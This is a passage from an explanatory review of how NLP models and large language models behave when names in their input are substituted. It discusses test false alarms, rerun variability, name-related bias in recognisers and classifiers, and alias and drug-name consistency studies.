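Partial names can also cause false alarms. A model may answer "Maria Lopez" for the original text and "Yusuf" after Amina Yusuf replaces her. The test has to map the full name and each part of it to its replacement before comparing, or it will report an error when the model has only dropped a first name. Comparing the two answers directly with a similarity score would be worse, because the score measures how similar the names are according to its underlying language model, which has no bearing on whether the answer followed the substitution.

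These faults account for a larger share of reports when the system is better. Suppose that 5% of substitutions are faulty and half of those change the output, causing violations in 2.5% of groups. If the system also fails in 10% of the valid groups, about 21% of the reports are false alarms. If a better system fails in only 1% of the valid groups, about 72% are. Report precision measured on a weak model therefore overestimates the precision for a strong one. Cho and colleagues found similar proportions of false alarms for all three models, but the models' failure rates of 14% to 21% are too close together to test this effect.

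### Telling the effect of a name from chance

An LLM's answers can vary between runs on the same text, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to hardware and software. A violation that arises this way still contains an error, but it wrongly suggests that the name affected the answer.

Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 failed groups nine times, for ten runs in all. They play down instability because 62% of these groups failed in most of the runs and 28% failed in all ten. The same results also mean that 72% of the groups passed at least once with no change to the texts, and that about 61% of the reruns failed.

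One of the 36 relations gives a more direct measure by submitting the same text twice and checking whether the answer stays the same. It failed in 10% of groups, while same-category replacement failed in 37% of almost the same number of groups over the same four tasks. Replacement therefore led to many more failures than chance would, but a tester would see roughly a quarter of that failure rate with nothing replaced. The 10% includes harmless rewording that the similarity score counted as a different answer, so the comparison accounts for some false alarms as well as real changes in the answer.

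A tester who wants to isolate the effect of a name should repeat both versions of the text. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i with the old name and qᵢ its probability with the new one. Two runs with the old name disagree with probability r = 1 − Σpᵢ², two runs with the new name disagree with probability r′ = 1 − Σqᵢ², and one run of each disagrees with probability v = 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. It follows that

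v − (r + r′)/2 = ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the name does not change the probability of any answer. The equation also holds for averages over many texts, so running each version of each text twice is enough to estimate the left-hand side.

Suppose a system rates a review as positive in 90% of runs with "Anna" and 60% of runs with "Fatima", and as neutral otherwise. Then r is 18%, r′ is 48% and v is 42%. A tester who repeated only the "Fatima" version would find more disagreement between identical texts than between different names, and might conclude that the name has no effect. Subtracting the average of r and r′ from v instead gives 42 − 33 = 9 percentage points. This difference is small because it is the square of the change in probability (0.3² = 0.09), so it is better for detecting an effect than for describing its size. To describe the size, the tester should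 report the two probabilities.

Two runs are far too few to decide whether the name affects a particular review's rating. With ten runs of each version, nine positive ratings for "Anna" and three for "Fatima" would be fairly strong evidence of an effect, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). But among 1,000 reviews on which the name has no effect, up to about 20 could show such a gap. A tester who selects the reviews with the largest gaps should run them again before reporting them.

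Repeating a test doesn't separate real errors from false alarms. In the inspected sample, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms failed in all ten runs. Among false alarms caused by a faulty change to the text, 46% failed every time, because the text is faulty in every run. Among those caused by the comparison of outputs, only 0% to 11% did, depending on the type. Keeping only the violations that always recur would therefore remove most of the comparison errors, but faulty texts would make up a larger share of the remaining violations.

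### Filtering the inputs

A tester can discard doubtful follow-up inputs before running the system. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this filtering on small models trained to classify film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. One filter uses a language model to check whether the original text and the follow-up input imply each other. The other discards follow-up inputs that are much harder for a language model to predict than the original, a sign of clumsy writing.

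The filters removed most of the apparent failures. When a program deleted an important word from a film review, one model's prediction changed in 17.6% of cases, but the variant also passed both filters in only 1.7% of all cases. To see whether the filters were right, Chen and Besenk asked people to judge a sample of variants. The implication filter accepted 189 of them, and people agreed that 179 (94.7%) kept the original label. It rejected 108, but people thought that 66 of those had kept the label too. The filter therefore raised the share of valid variants from about 82% to 94.7%, but discarded more than a quarter of the valid ones. The fluency filter raised the share of fluent variants only from 70% to 76%.

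Good variants also took longer to make. Rewriting the text with an LLM and checking the result took about 4.71 seconds per variant, compared with 0.22 seconds for simple rules. At those rates, a million variants would take 55 days instead of two and a half.

Neither filter works well for names. "Anna was delighted with the hotel" does not imply that Fatima was delighted, so the implication filter would reject nearly every correct replacement of one person with another. It works only for aliases. The fluency filter penalises words to which a language model assigns low probability, including rare and foreign names, which are often the ones the tester most wants to try. It is better to check directly that the new name has the same specific entity type, that its gender matches where pronouns require it, that no one else in the text has that name, and that every mention was replaced. A tester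 can also read a few dozen sentence templates and fill them with thousands of names, which gives more control but less varied texts.

Another option is to make the change in a formal language, where its validity can be proved. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from reasoning problems that come with a translation into first-order logic, changed the formulas by rules that preserve their meaning, and used an LLM to turn the result back into English. One kind of change renames a person or a property consistently throughout the problem. The six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, changed their answer in 33% of these cases.

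The researchers report that only 1.4% of violations were false alarms, which would be far lower than any figure for ordinary text. GPT-5.4 screened 360 reports and flagged 54 as doubtful, and the researchers read those 54 and found five false alarms. Nobody read the other 306, so the true share could be higher. If 5% of them were also false alarms, the overall share would be about 5.6%, which is still low. However, few real texts come with a logical translation, so the method is of little use for hotel reviews or medical notes.

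### Comparing the outputs better

The surest way to avoid comparison errors is to have the system choose its answer from a fixed list. The LGMT tests required an answer of true, false or unknown in a set format, and the audit found only one false alarm caused by a misread output. This method works for products that produce labels, but making a product that writes free text choose a label tests a different behaviour.

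Translation has no such shortcut. Xie and colleagues examined the false alarms of earlier methods on Google's English-to-Chinese translations. For the method that blanks out the replaced word and compares the rest, 72.5% of false alarms involved synonyms it failed to recognise, and 40.6% arose because it compared whole sentences too coarsely, with some having both causes. Their own method, which compares meanings group by group, raised the F1 for identifying violations by an average of 29.9% over five earlier methods. Yet 30% to 43% of its reports were false alarms in the list that Cho and colleagues compiled. Finer comparison finds more real errors and avoids many false alarms, but it can't fix a bad substitution, and the program that matches words across languages also makes mistakes.

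### Language models as judges

An LLM can judge whether two outputs conflict, and it handles answers like "unknown" and "the passage doesn't say" better than a similarity score does. The judge then becomes part of the test oracle, so people have to check it too. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues found that people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automatic judges had flagged. At that rate, a developer has to read over 1,600 reports to find 100 real errors, compared with about 160 at the 62% that Cho and colleagues measured.

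Real errors were rare in that study, so even a judge with a modest error rate would produce mostly false reports, just as a slightly faulty substitution program does when the system under test is strong. A judge is more useful for choosing which reports a person should read than for giving the final verdict. In the LGMT audit, GPT-5.4 cut the number of reports to read from 360 to 54, although 49 of its 54 warnings were unfounded. The tester also needs to read a random sample of the reports the judge didn't flag, to find out what it misses.

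### Deciding what to read first

A tester who can't remove the false alarms can still rank the reports so that likely real errors come first. Cho and colleagues suggest ranking them by relation, since some relations produce fewer false alarms than others, and by how far the similarity score is from the threshold. They did not test how well this ranking works. Their reruns suggest also ranking by persistence, or how often a failure recurs, but only for texts that have passed a check of the substitution, because failures from broken texts are the most persistent. Ten runs also take many model calls. If every rerun covers both texts, repeating 99,099 groups nine times takes about 1.8 million calls, more than the original test.

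Terragni recommends running the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate, which doesn't require reading individual failures. False alarms matter less for this purpose as long as their number stays the same. Those caused by faulty texts should stay roughly constant because the texts don't change, but the number caused by the comparison may vary. If a new model writes "the passage does not say" where the old one wrote "unknown", the failure rate can rise even though the new model makes no more errors. A developer who sees a jump should therefore read some of the new violations before concluding that the model got worse.

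## On which names do models trained for a single task fail?

Models trained for a single task tend to fail on names that were rare in their training data and on names that can also refer to something else, such as a surname that is also a city. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2023, when researchers usually took a general language model such as BERT and trained it further on labelled examples of one task. LLMs have since replaced these models for much of this work, so most of the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

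Most of these researchers started from a labeled benchmark and carried each correct answer over to the altered text as a "transferred label". This let them measure accuracy before and after the change as well as count consistency violations. The studies of entity recognition, reading comprehension and relation extraction mostly used this method, while those of sentiment and toxicity needed no labels.

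### People's names from 15 countries

In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) tested how well recognisers find the names of people from the world's 15 most populous countries. For each country, they collected 20 common first names and 10 family names, and paired each first name with a random family name. China and the United States each had two lists. The second American list was deliberately difficult, with Native American and African American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

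They then replaced every person in the CoNLL03 test set with a single name, one name at a time. Full names replaced full names, first names replaced first names, and last names replaced last names. If a news story mentioned somebody by a single word, their program searched for a full name containing that word to determine whether it was a first or last name. Each country's score is an average over 20 versions of the test set, one for each name. They did not change the training data.

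The table shows BERT's scores on people's names, with the F1 of an older recogniser that also looks at the letters within each word.

| Names in the test set | BERT precision | BERT recall | BERT F1 | Letter-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| United States, common | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| Russia | 98.4 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| India | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
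| Ethiopia | 98.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Nigeria | 98.2 | 90.2 | 93.8 | 96.8 |
| United States, difficult | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Vietnam | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 84.5 |

BERT's drop in performance was almost entirely in recall. When it marked a word as part of a person's name, it was nearly always right, but it missed 15.8% of the words in Vietnamese names, compared with 1.9% in the original text. The fall in F1 from 98.2 to 89.8 obscures this increase of about eight times. However, BERT did better with Russian and Indian names than with the original ones.

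With only 20 names per country, a few names can pull down a country's average, and small differences between countries mean little. For a third recogniser, which treats each word as a unit, the two worst names were "Trinity Washington" (an F1 of 37.8), which looks like a place, and the Vietnamese name "My On" (37.9), which looks like two English words. Another Vietnamese name, "Thien Thai", scored 62.5. Without "My On" and "Thien Thai", this recogniser's average for Vietnam would be 88.0 instead of 84.2.

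Agarwal and colleagues also replaced places and organisations along with people. They sorted organisations by hand into kinds such as airlines, banks and newspapers, so that one bank would replace another. BERT's F1 across all entity types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The word-based recogniser's F1 fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6 respectively. In one sentence, it labelled the Vietnamese newspaper Tien Phong as a person, although the word "newspaper" came just before the name.

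Small recognisers still have this weakness if their training data is narrow. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) studied models that find personal details in hospital notes so that the hospital can remove them. They took notes whose real details were already blanked out and filled the gaps with made-up ones. BERT trained on 1,000 notes with American details had a recall of 0.99 on similar notes, but its recall on details typical of five other language communities ranged from 0.75 for Bengali to 0.83 for French. These details included addresses and phone numbers, so names may account for only part of the drop in recall.

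Training on more varied details largely solved the problem. BERT's recall was above 0.98 for each of the five communities, even when the training data included the other communities but not that one. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, had a recall of 0.95 to 0.97 on the unfamiliar details without this training, but it also removed many words that were not personal details. Llama processed about 10 words per second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT, which is a good reason for a hospital to keep using BERT.

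### New names for the answers to questions

Yan and colleagues tested three reading comprehension models on questions whose answer is a person, an organisation or a place. Their program changes the name in four steps:

1. It finds the entity in the correct answer and identifies its type.
2. It marks the parts of the name that it can change and what kind of name each part is, such as a woman's first name or a city. In an organisation's name, it marks only place names, other proper nouns and rare words.
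3. It picks a new name of the same kind at random from the chosen source.
4. It replaces the old name throughout the passage, the question and the stored answer.

The manual check of TriviaQA questions also found the second step to be correct in 93.3% of cases for people and places and 86.7% for organisations. If faults in the second and fourth steps are independent, the accuracies of the two steps put the share of altered questions with at least one fault at 10% to 19%.

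The scores below are the percentage of questions for which BERT's answer exactly matched a correct one, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Original | Names from the same test set | Real-world names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
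| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

Faulty substitutions could explain the entire 2.4-point loss on SQuAD with real-world names, but they are probably too rare to explain the 23-point loss on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA loss was already more than 14 points when the new names came from the same test set, so most of the 23-point loss came from removing the original name, not from introducing an unfamiliar one.

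SearchQA and TriviaQA, the two datasets with large losses, are the ones whose passages may lack evidence for the answer, both in training and in the test. If a training passage mentions the novelist Jack Higgins but not the fact in question, a model can still reduce its training error by learning that "Jack Higgins" is often the answer to questions about British authors. BERT's errors on TriviaQA fit this explanation. The share of its wrong answers that had no word in common with the correct one rose from 69% to 78% with real-world names and to 87% with random strings, so it was increasingly choosing the wrong entity altogether.

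Replacing place names caused the largest drop in performance. With real-world names as substitutes, BERT lost 36 points on TriviaQA questions about places, compared with 19 for people and 17 for organisations. Yan and colleagues point out that the training data contained only about 12,000 different place names but 54,000 names of people, so the model had less variety to learn from. Another likely reason is that the text around a place name often contains facts that are true only of that place.

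The origin of a person's name also affected scores. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6 with American names and 44.8 with Chinese ones. The gap was only about 4 points (69.1 and 65.2) for SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to fill in whole hidden phrases. Among American first names, the researchers found no evidence that popularity mattered.

SpanBERT also coped much better with random strings, scoring 51.9 on TriviaQA where BERT scored 25.4. A larger version of the same model hardly helped. To improve SpanBERT, the researchers continued its general training, hiding a complete entity name half of the time so that the model had to predict it from context. With real-world names, this raised its score on SearchQA from 57.9 to 59.3 but lowered it on SQuAD from 84.9 to 84.3. With random strings, its score on TriviaQA rose from 51.9 to 55.5. Some of these gains were not statistically significant, and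 all were small compared with the original losses.

When Siro and Ajayi tested the large versions of three models with African names, the models lost only 1.5 to 3.9 points. The test used SQuAD2.0, in which about half the questions have no answer in the passage and the model should recognise this. BERT's overall score fell only from 80.8 to 79.3 because a drop from 79.4 to 71.5 on questions with an answer was partly offset by a rise from 82.3 to 87.1 on questions without one. With African names, BERT apparently decided more often that a question had no answer.

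The large models lost more points than their smaller versions after the substitution (3.5 against 2.3 for RoBERTa, for example), although they still scored higher. These results do not support Siro and Ajayi's conclusion that large models are more robust. Some of the losses may also come from bad substitutions. In their illustration, a sentence about the Normans giving their name to Normandy becomes one about the Aremu giving theirs to Nairobi, which the new sentence wrongly places in Nigeria.

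### Relations between people and organisations

In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) found that relation extractors lost more than 25 F1 points when the entities in test sentences were replaced. They used TACRED, a standard dataset in which each sentence has two marked entities, and first discarded the more than 10% of test sentences that had a wrongly marked entity. They then replaced people and organisations with random ones of the same type, drawn from over 900,000 people and almost 25,000 organisations on Wikipedia. The F1 of LUKE, one of the best extractors at the time, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, and that of IRE fell from 74.6 to 49.3.

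These scores come from a search for names that cause errors. Whenever the extractor still gave the right answer, the program replaced the names again, up to 200 times. If an extractor fails on a sentence with only 1% of names, the probability that it gets through 200 independent replacements is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the test would usually count that sentence as a failure. The results therefore show that many sentences have some name that causes an error, but not how often a new name would cause one in ordinary use.

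In one example, the text mentions "Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher", and LUKE correctly identified the two people as parent and child. After replacing their names with Matti Koistinen and Sanju Yadav, the test found that LUKE no longer detected any relation between them. The new names don't share a surname, but the word "mother" still shows how the two are related.

In *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025), He, Chu and colleagues criticise this method for putting no limit on how odd the new sentence can be. They generated several versions of each TACRED sentence with same-type entities from Wikidata, and kept the one that a language model scored as most natural. LUKE's F1 still fell from 70.8 to 44.4. They chose replacements that give no hint of the correct relation, so this drop is not an average over names either.

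They also used the metamorphic relation to train the extractors. For each training sentence, their program creates a version with other names. If P is the extractor's probability distribution over relations for the original sentence and P′ is the one for the new version, training adds a penalty proportional to

½ [D(P‖P′) + D(P′‖P)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty is zero only if the names make no difference to the prediction. Together with a second, much less important change to the training, this raised LUKE's F1 on the altered sentences from 44.4 to 62.4 and IRE's from 50.9 to 70.0. Their F1 on the original sentences changed by less than a point. The names used in training came only from the training set, so the extractors had not simply learned the new names in the test.

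### Sentiment and toxicity

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) assumed that a comment should get the same score whichever person it names, so they needed no labels. They tested a sentiment model, which scores text from −1 to 1, and a toxicity model, which estimates how abusive a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. The toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

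They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources, such as Reddit and politicians' Facebook pages. Each comment contained "he", "she" or a similar pronoun, which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures. Starting from pronouns meant that the comments did not already favour the names of one culture. Let f(x) be the score of the original comment x, and f(xₙ) its score with the name n. They define four measures:

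- ScoreSens is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments. It is calculated separately for each name, and its sign shows whether the name raises or lowers scores.
- ScoreDev is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, averaged over comments.
- ScoreRange is the difference between the highest and lowest f(xₙ), averaged over comments.
- LabelDist compares the set A of comments that the model labels as toxic with the pronoun and the set B that it labels as toxic with a name. It is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over names.

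For toxicity, ScoreDev was just over 0.02 and ScoreRange was 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the source. For sentiment, ScoreDev was 0.07 to 0.08 and ScoreRange was 0.36 to 0.42. The sentiment model was more sensitive to names, even allowing for its scale being twice as wide. On Reddit comments, some names raised toxicity scores by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered them by almost 0.02.

LabelDist ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the score the researchers required for the label "toxic". They read this as roughly 10% to 40% of toxic comments changing their label, but the measure also counts comments that become toxic. If 100 comments are labeled toxic with the pronoun, and substituting a name causes 10 of them to lose the label and 10 others to gain it, LabelDist is 1 − 90/110, or 0.18. Part of the change may also come from using any name at all instead of a pronoun.

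Famous people have reputations, so we can't infer from these results how a model treats ordinary names. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested common names from different countries, again without labels. They replaced the names of people in 8,891 English tweets, making 50 variants of each tweet per country, and ran four widely used classifiers on them. The emotion classifier labelled 60% more tweets as angry with Moroccan names than with the original names, compared with 4% more with American names.

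British names led to 23.5% more hate speech labels, but the classifier labelled so few tweets as hate speech that this increase was only about 0.2% of all tweets. Moroccan names led to 2% more. Negative sentiment became more common with names from every country the paper lists, including the United States (5.0%), India (7.9%) and Poland (3.4%). Replacing names therefore seems to have an effect in itself, so comparing countries with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original tweets.

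Barriere and Cifuentes suspected that the models favour names that were common in their training data. Among variants of the same tweet, they correlated the probability of a positive label with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less likely under a language model. The correlation was −0.14, so variants with more familiar names tended to get slightly more positive predictions, but familiarity explains very little of the variation.

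### When is dependence on a name a bias?

A model's output should sometimes depend on the name. As Prabhakaran and colleagues point out, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different sentiment scores. They argue that trends over many comments still reveal a bias even if the assumption that names shouldn't matter fails in some of them. That is reasonable for pronouns in ordinary comments, because few sentences compare "he" to a famous person.

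If changing a name changes the label when it should not, one of the labels is wrong. Whether the error also reflects an unfair bias depends on the pattern of errors and whom they affect. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish unfairness to individuals, where a system treats similar people differently, from unfairness to groups, where its scores or labels depend statistically on group membership.

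Suppose two toxicity models give a comment the same score when "Anna" replaces the original pronoun. When "Fatima" replaces it instead, the first model raises the score by 0.1 in half the comments and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, while the second raises it by 0.1 in all of them. Both models have the same ScoreDev and could have the same failure rate. But ScoreSens for "Fatima" is zero for the first model, which is unreliable, and 0.1 for the second, which consistently treats comments about Fatima as more toxic. To find a bias, a tester therefore has to track the direction of the score changes for each name, and test many names from each group to rule out a peculiarity of one name.

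A name can harm the people who have it whether it raises or lowers the toxicity score. If a website removes comments that score as toxic, it will remove more harmless comments about people whose names raise the score and miss more abuse of people whose names lower it. Similarly, the classifier that labels more tweets as hate speech when they contain British names could be wrongly flagging more tweets about British people, or missing more abuse of everyone else. We can't tell which without knowing the correct labels for the tweets.

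The harm is clearer when a program removes names from medical records. If it misses 2% of the names in one community and 16% in another, names in the second community are eight times as likely to be exposed. The program is biased in its effects whether it failed to use the context or never learned those names.

### Do models learn names instead of context?

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that recognisers may memorise names instead of using the context to identify them. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a second study, measured how well a recogniser does with only the word or only its context. On CoNLL03, BERT had an F1 of 92.5 with the full sentence, 80.3 with each word on its own, and 51.6 with the sentence but without the word it had to label.

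Memorising names helps a model on CoNLL03, because about 65% of the words in the test names also occur in the training names. On another news dataset, MUC-6, BERT scored 76.5 from words alone and 73.5 from context alone. Context is unusually helpful there because 35% of the people have a title such as "Mr." before their name. How much a recogniser seems to rely on names therefore depends partly on the dataset.

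One defence of memorising names is that they carry information the context lacks. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases in which an older recogniser had labelled a word wrongly from context alone, and showed people the same sentences with the word hidden. The majority chose the right label in only 23.5% of cases and a wrong one in 55.5%, with no majority in the other 21%. A system that ignored names would make many of these mistakes too. However, the recogniser had got all 200 of these cases wrong. In 20 cases that it got right, people were right 17 times, so the context is often enough.

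Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, make a similar objection to random replacement. In "James won the league", only the name suggests whether the winner is a person or a team, so a label that changes after a swap may not be an error. They therefore kept the original names and looked for Wikipedia sentences in which the context makes the entity type clear but the name suggests a different type, such as a sentence about the location of Obama, a city in Japan.

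They chose sentences that one recogniser labelled wrongly with high confidence but that a simple program, given only the context, labelled correctly. A person checked these and removed only 1.3%, leaving 5,275 sentences. As a control, they collected 5,192 sentences with the same names used in the expected way, such as Obama for the president. After training on CoNLL03, BERT had an F1 of 98.7 on the control sentences and 75.5 on the difficult ones. An older type of recogniser scored 99.6 on the control sentences and 27.6 on the difficult ones.

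This is the strongest evidence that recognisers neglect context, because the sentences contained the clues they needed and a very simple program could use them. It is weak evidence of how common the problem is, since the researchers selected sentences that had already misled another recogniser. Training on OntoNotes, which is four times as large as CoNLL03, did not improve BERT's score. Adding noise to the names during training, to make them less informative, raised scores on the difficult sentences by about 13 points without reducing ordinary accuracy.

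In relation extraction, much of the information a model gets from a name is the entity's type. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, gave BERT different parts of the TACRED sentences. Its F1 was 68.3 with the full text and 68.6 when labels such as "person" replaced the names, but fell to 57.0 when the names were hidden completely. With only the two names, BERT scored 46.6, which is high for a task that is supposed to require reading the sentence. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) reports that models sometimes do better with only the names than with the text and the names hidden.

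Peng and colleagues examined the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them, the text clearly expressed the relation, so BERT had probably been relying on the names. In the other 58%, the sentence without its names was ambiguous or gave people too little information to identify the relation. The success of consistency training on TACRED suggests that much of the reliance on particular names is avoidable, but a model still needs to know what kind of thing a name refers to.

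A tester can find out which problem a recogniser has by putting a name it missed into a sentence that makes the type unmistakable, such as Agarwal and colleagues' examples "My name is X" and "The CEO of X resigned". If the recogniser still misses the name, it is not using the context. If it now finds the name, the original sentence probably gave too little evidence of the type, and training on a wider range of names is the more promising remedy.

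## Do large language models answer differently when only the name changes?

Large language models often change their answer when only a name changes, especially when they have to answer from memory. The best recent models are much more consistent when the text they are given contains everything they need. Cho and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found a 37% failure rate when an entity was replaced with another of the same category. That figure combines both situations, which other studies measure separately.

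### Two names for the same person

In a closed-book question, a name can normally be replaced only with an alias. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset for this kind of test. Its facts come from Wikidata, such as David Guetta's occupation (DJ). Its aliases come from Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Wikipedia's editors sort many redirects by type, and the researchers picked 33 types that are clearly variants of a name, such as birth names, initialisms and common misspellings.

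The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair ask for the same fact, but one names the entity by its Wikipedia article title and the other by an alias. Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on these pairs, from a 2023 Pythia model with 410 million parameters to the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. The others included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and four sizes of OLMo 2. All are well behind the best models of late 2026.

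Each model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other in a noticeable share of pairs. Pythia-12B answered "DJ" for David Guetta but "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Sometimes only the alias produced the correct answer. When asked which sport José García Castro plays, the same model answered "baseball", but it correctly answered "soccer" for Pepillo II, another name for him.

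The models were most consistent when names differed only slightly in spelling, such as by a missing accent or full stop. They were least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations, especially initialisms. Misspellings and other common errors fell in between. Longer versions of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they often contain part of the usual name. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent, with exceptions. The pattern was much the same when the researchers reworded the questions.

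Some of the failures with initialisms may be excusable, because an initialism can stand for several things and the question gives no context to show which is meant. Nishida and colleagues removed aliases identical to another entity's name in Wikidata, which should exclude most of the ambiguous ones, though probably not all.

The paper gives exact counts for a pilot study, in which Pythia-12B answered 14,489 pairs made from an older set of questions:

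| | Right with the alias | Wrong with the alias |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the standard name | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong with the standard name | 608 | 6,775 |

In 23.7% of pairs, the model answered correctly under only one of the two names. Accuracy fell from 49% with the standard name to 34% with the alias. Switching to the alias changed more than four times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, whereas random noise would produce about equal numbers of each. The 14,489 pairs come from 4,292 facts, so entities with many aliases have a large influence on these figures.

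### The same pairs without labels

Nishida and colleagues compare the correctness of the two answers, which requires labels. A tester could drop the labels and require the two answers to match. This would also catch pairs in which both answers are wrong but different, such as "actor" and "footballer" for a DJ. RedirectQA counts these pairs as consistent.

If each question in the pilot has one correct answer, the 23.7% of pairs with one right answer and one wrong one are all violations. The 47% with two wrong answers are violations only if the answers differ. A tester without labels would therefore find a failure rate between 23.7% and 70.4%. Each violation includes at least one wrong answer, so the mean error rate must be at least half the failure rate, or at least 12% to 35%. The true mean error rate was 59%. The test would show that Pythia-12B is unreliable on these questions, but it would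 not measure how often the model is wrong.

The tester would also have to decide when two answers match. "Soccer" and "association football" are the same sport, so the comparison needs a list of aliases for answers as well as for subjects. Occupations are harder because one person can have several. For example, "DJ" and "record producer" are both right for David Guetta. Places of birth would give fewer false alarms.

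### Does a model learn facts separately under each name?

Nishida and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, which is public for three of the model families. They used a program that links names to Wikipedia articles to count how often each entity occurs under any name and how often it occurs under the exact name in the question. If a model learned facts separately under each name, only the exact-name count should predict whether it answers correctly.

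Both counts predicted accuracy. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with the log frequency of the entity and 0.18 with that of the particular name. Because the two frequencies are related, the researchers also calculated partial correlations, which remove whatever the other frequency explains. These were 0.15 for the entity and 0.06 for the name when the question used an alias, and 0.15 and −0.01 when it used the standard name. Facts that a model learns under one name therefore seem to be partly available under another.

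All these correlations are weak, and an entity's frequency explains only about 5% of the variation in Pythia-12B's accuracy. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the alias's frequency mattered more than the entity's (0.11 against 0.07).

A model could also fail because it doesn't know that the two names refer to the same entity. To check this, the researchers asked Pythia-12B questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. It accepted only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average accuracy of 52%, when guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence of ignorance, because a model of that age and size may just be bad at yes-or-no questions.

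### Brand names and generic names

Drug names suit alias tests because a brand name and its generic name should lead to the same medical answer. These tests also matter in practice because patients tend to use brand names, while exam questions mostly use generic ones. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic names with brand names in multiple-choice questions from two medical benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA.

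The researchers checked their substitutions more carefully than most do. They began with a public drug database and discarded brand names that are also ordinary words, such as "Today" and "Perform". Two physicians then read the altered questions and found subtler faults. In some questions, the program had replaced one ingredient of a combination drug with a brand name and left the other unchanged. In others, the new name belonged to a cream, but the patient was receiving the drug intravenously. After several rounds of corrections, the researchers had 525 pairs of names and 726 usable questions.

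They tested 23 models in June 2024. The table shows some of the average scores on the two benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy with original names | Accuracy with brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Command R+ | 60.9% | 52.9% |

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, and the average drop across all 23 was about 4 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 97.3% on the original questions is hard to believe, because it is far above the score of GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model. This casts some doubt on the results for commercial models.

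GPT-4o answers 21 fewer questions correctly when the names change. A consistency test would report at least that many violations and probably more, since answers that change from wrong to right offset some of those that change from right to wrong.

When Gallifant and colleagues asked the larger models to match brand and generic names directly, the models were right more than 97% of the time. So a model can correctly match Advil to ibuprofen and still do worse on a clinical question that mentions Advil. Name frequency may be part of the reason, as in RedirectQA. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had also memorised some of the exam questions.

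### Invented drugs with familiar endings

Names can also make a model seem to have learned more than it has. Related drugs often share an ending, such as "-cillin" for penicillins, so a model can identify ampicillin's drug class from its name alone. A test that replaces ampicillin with another penicillin and expects the same answer would not detect this.

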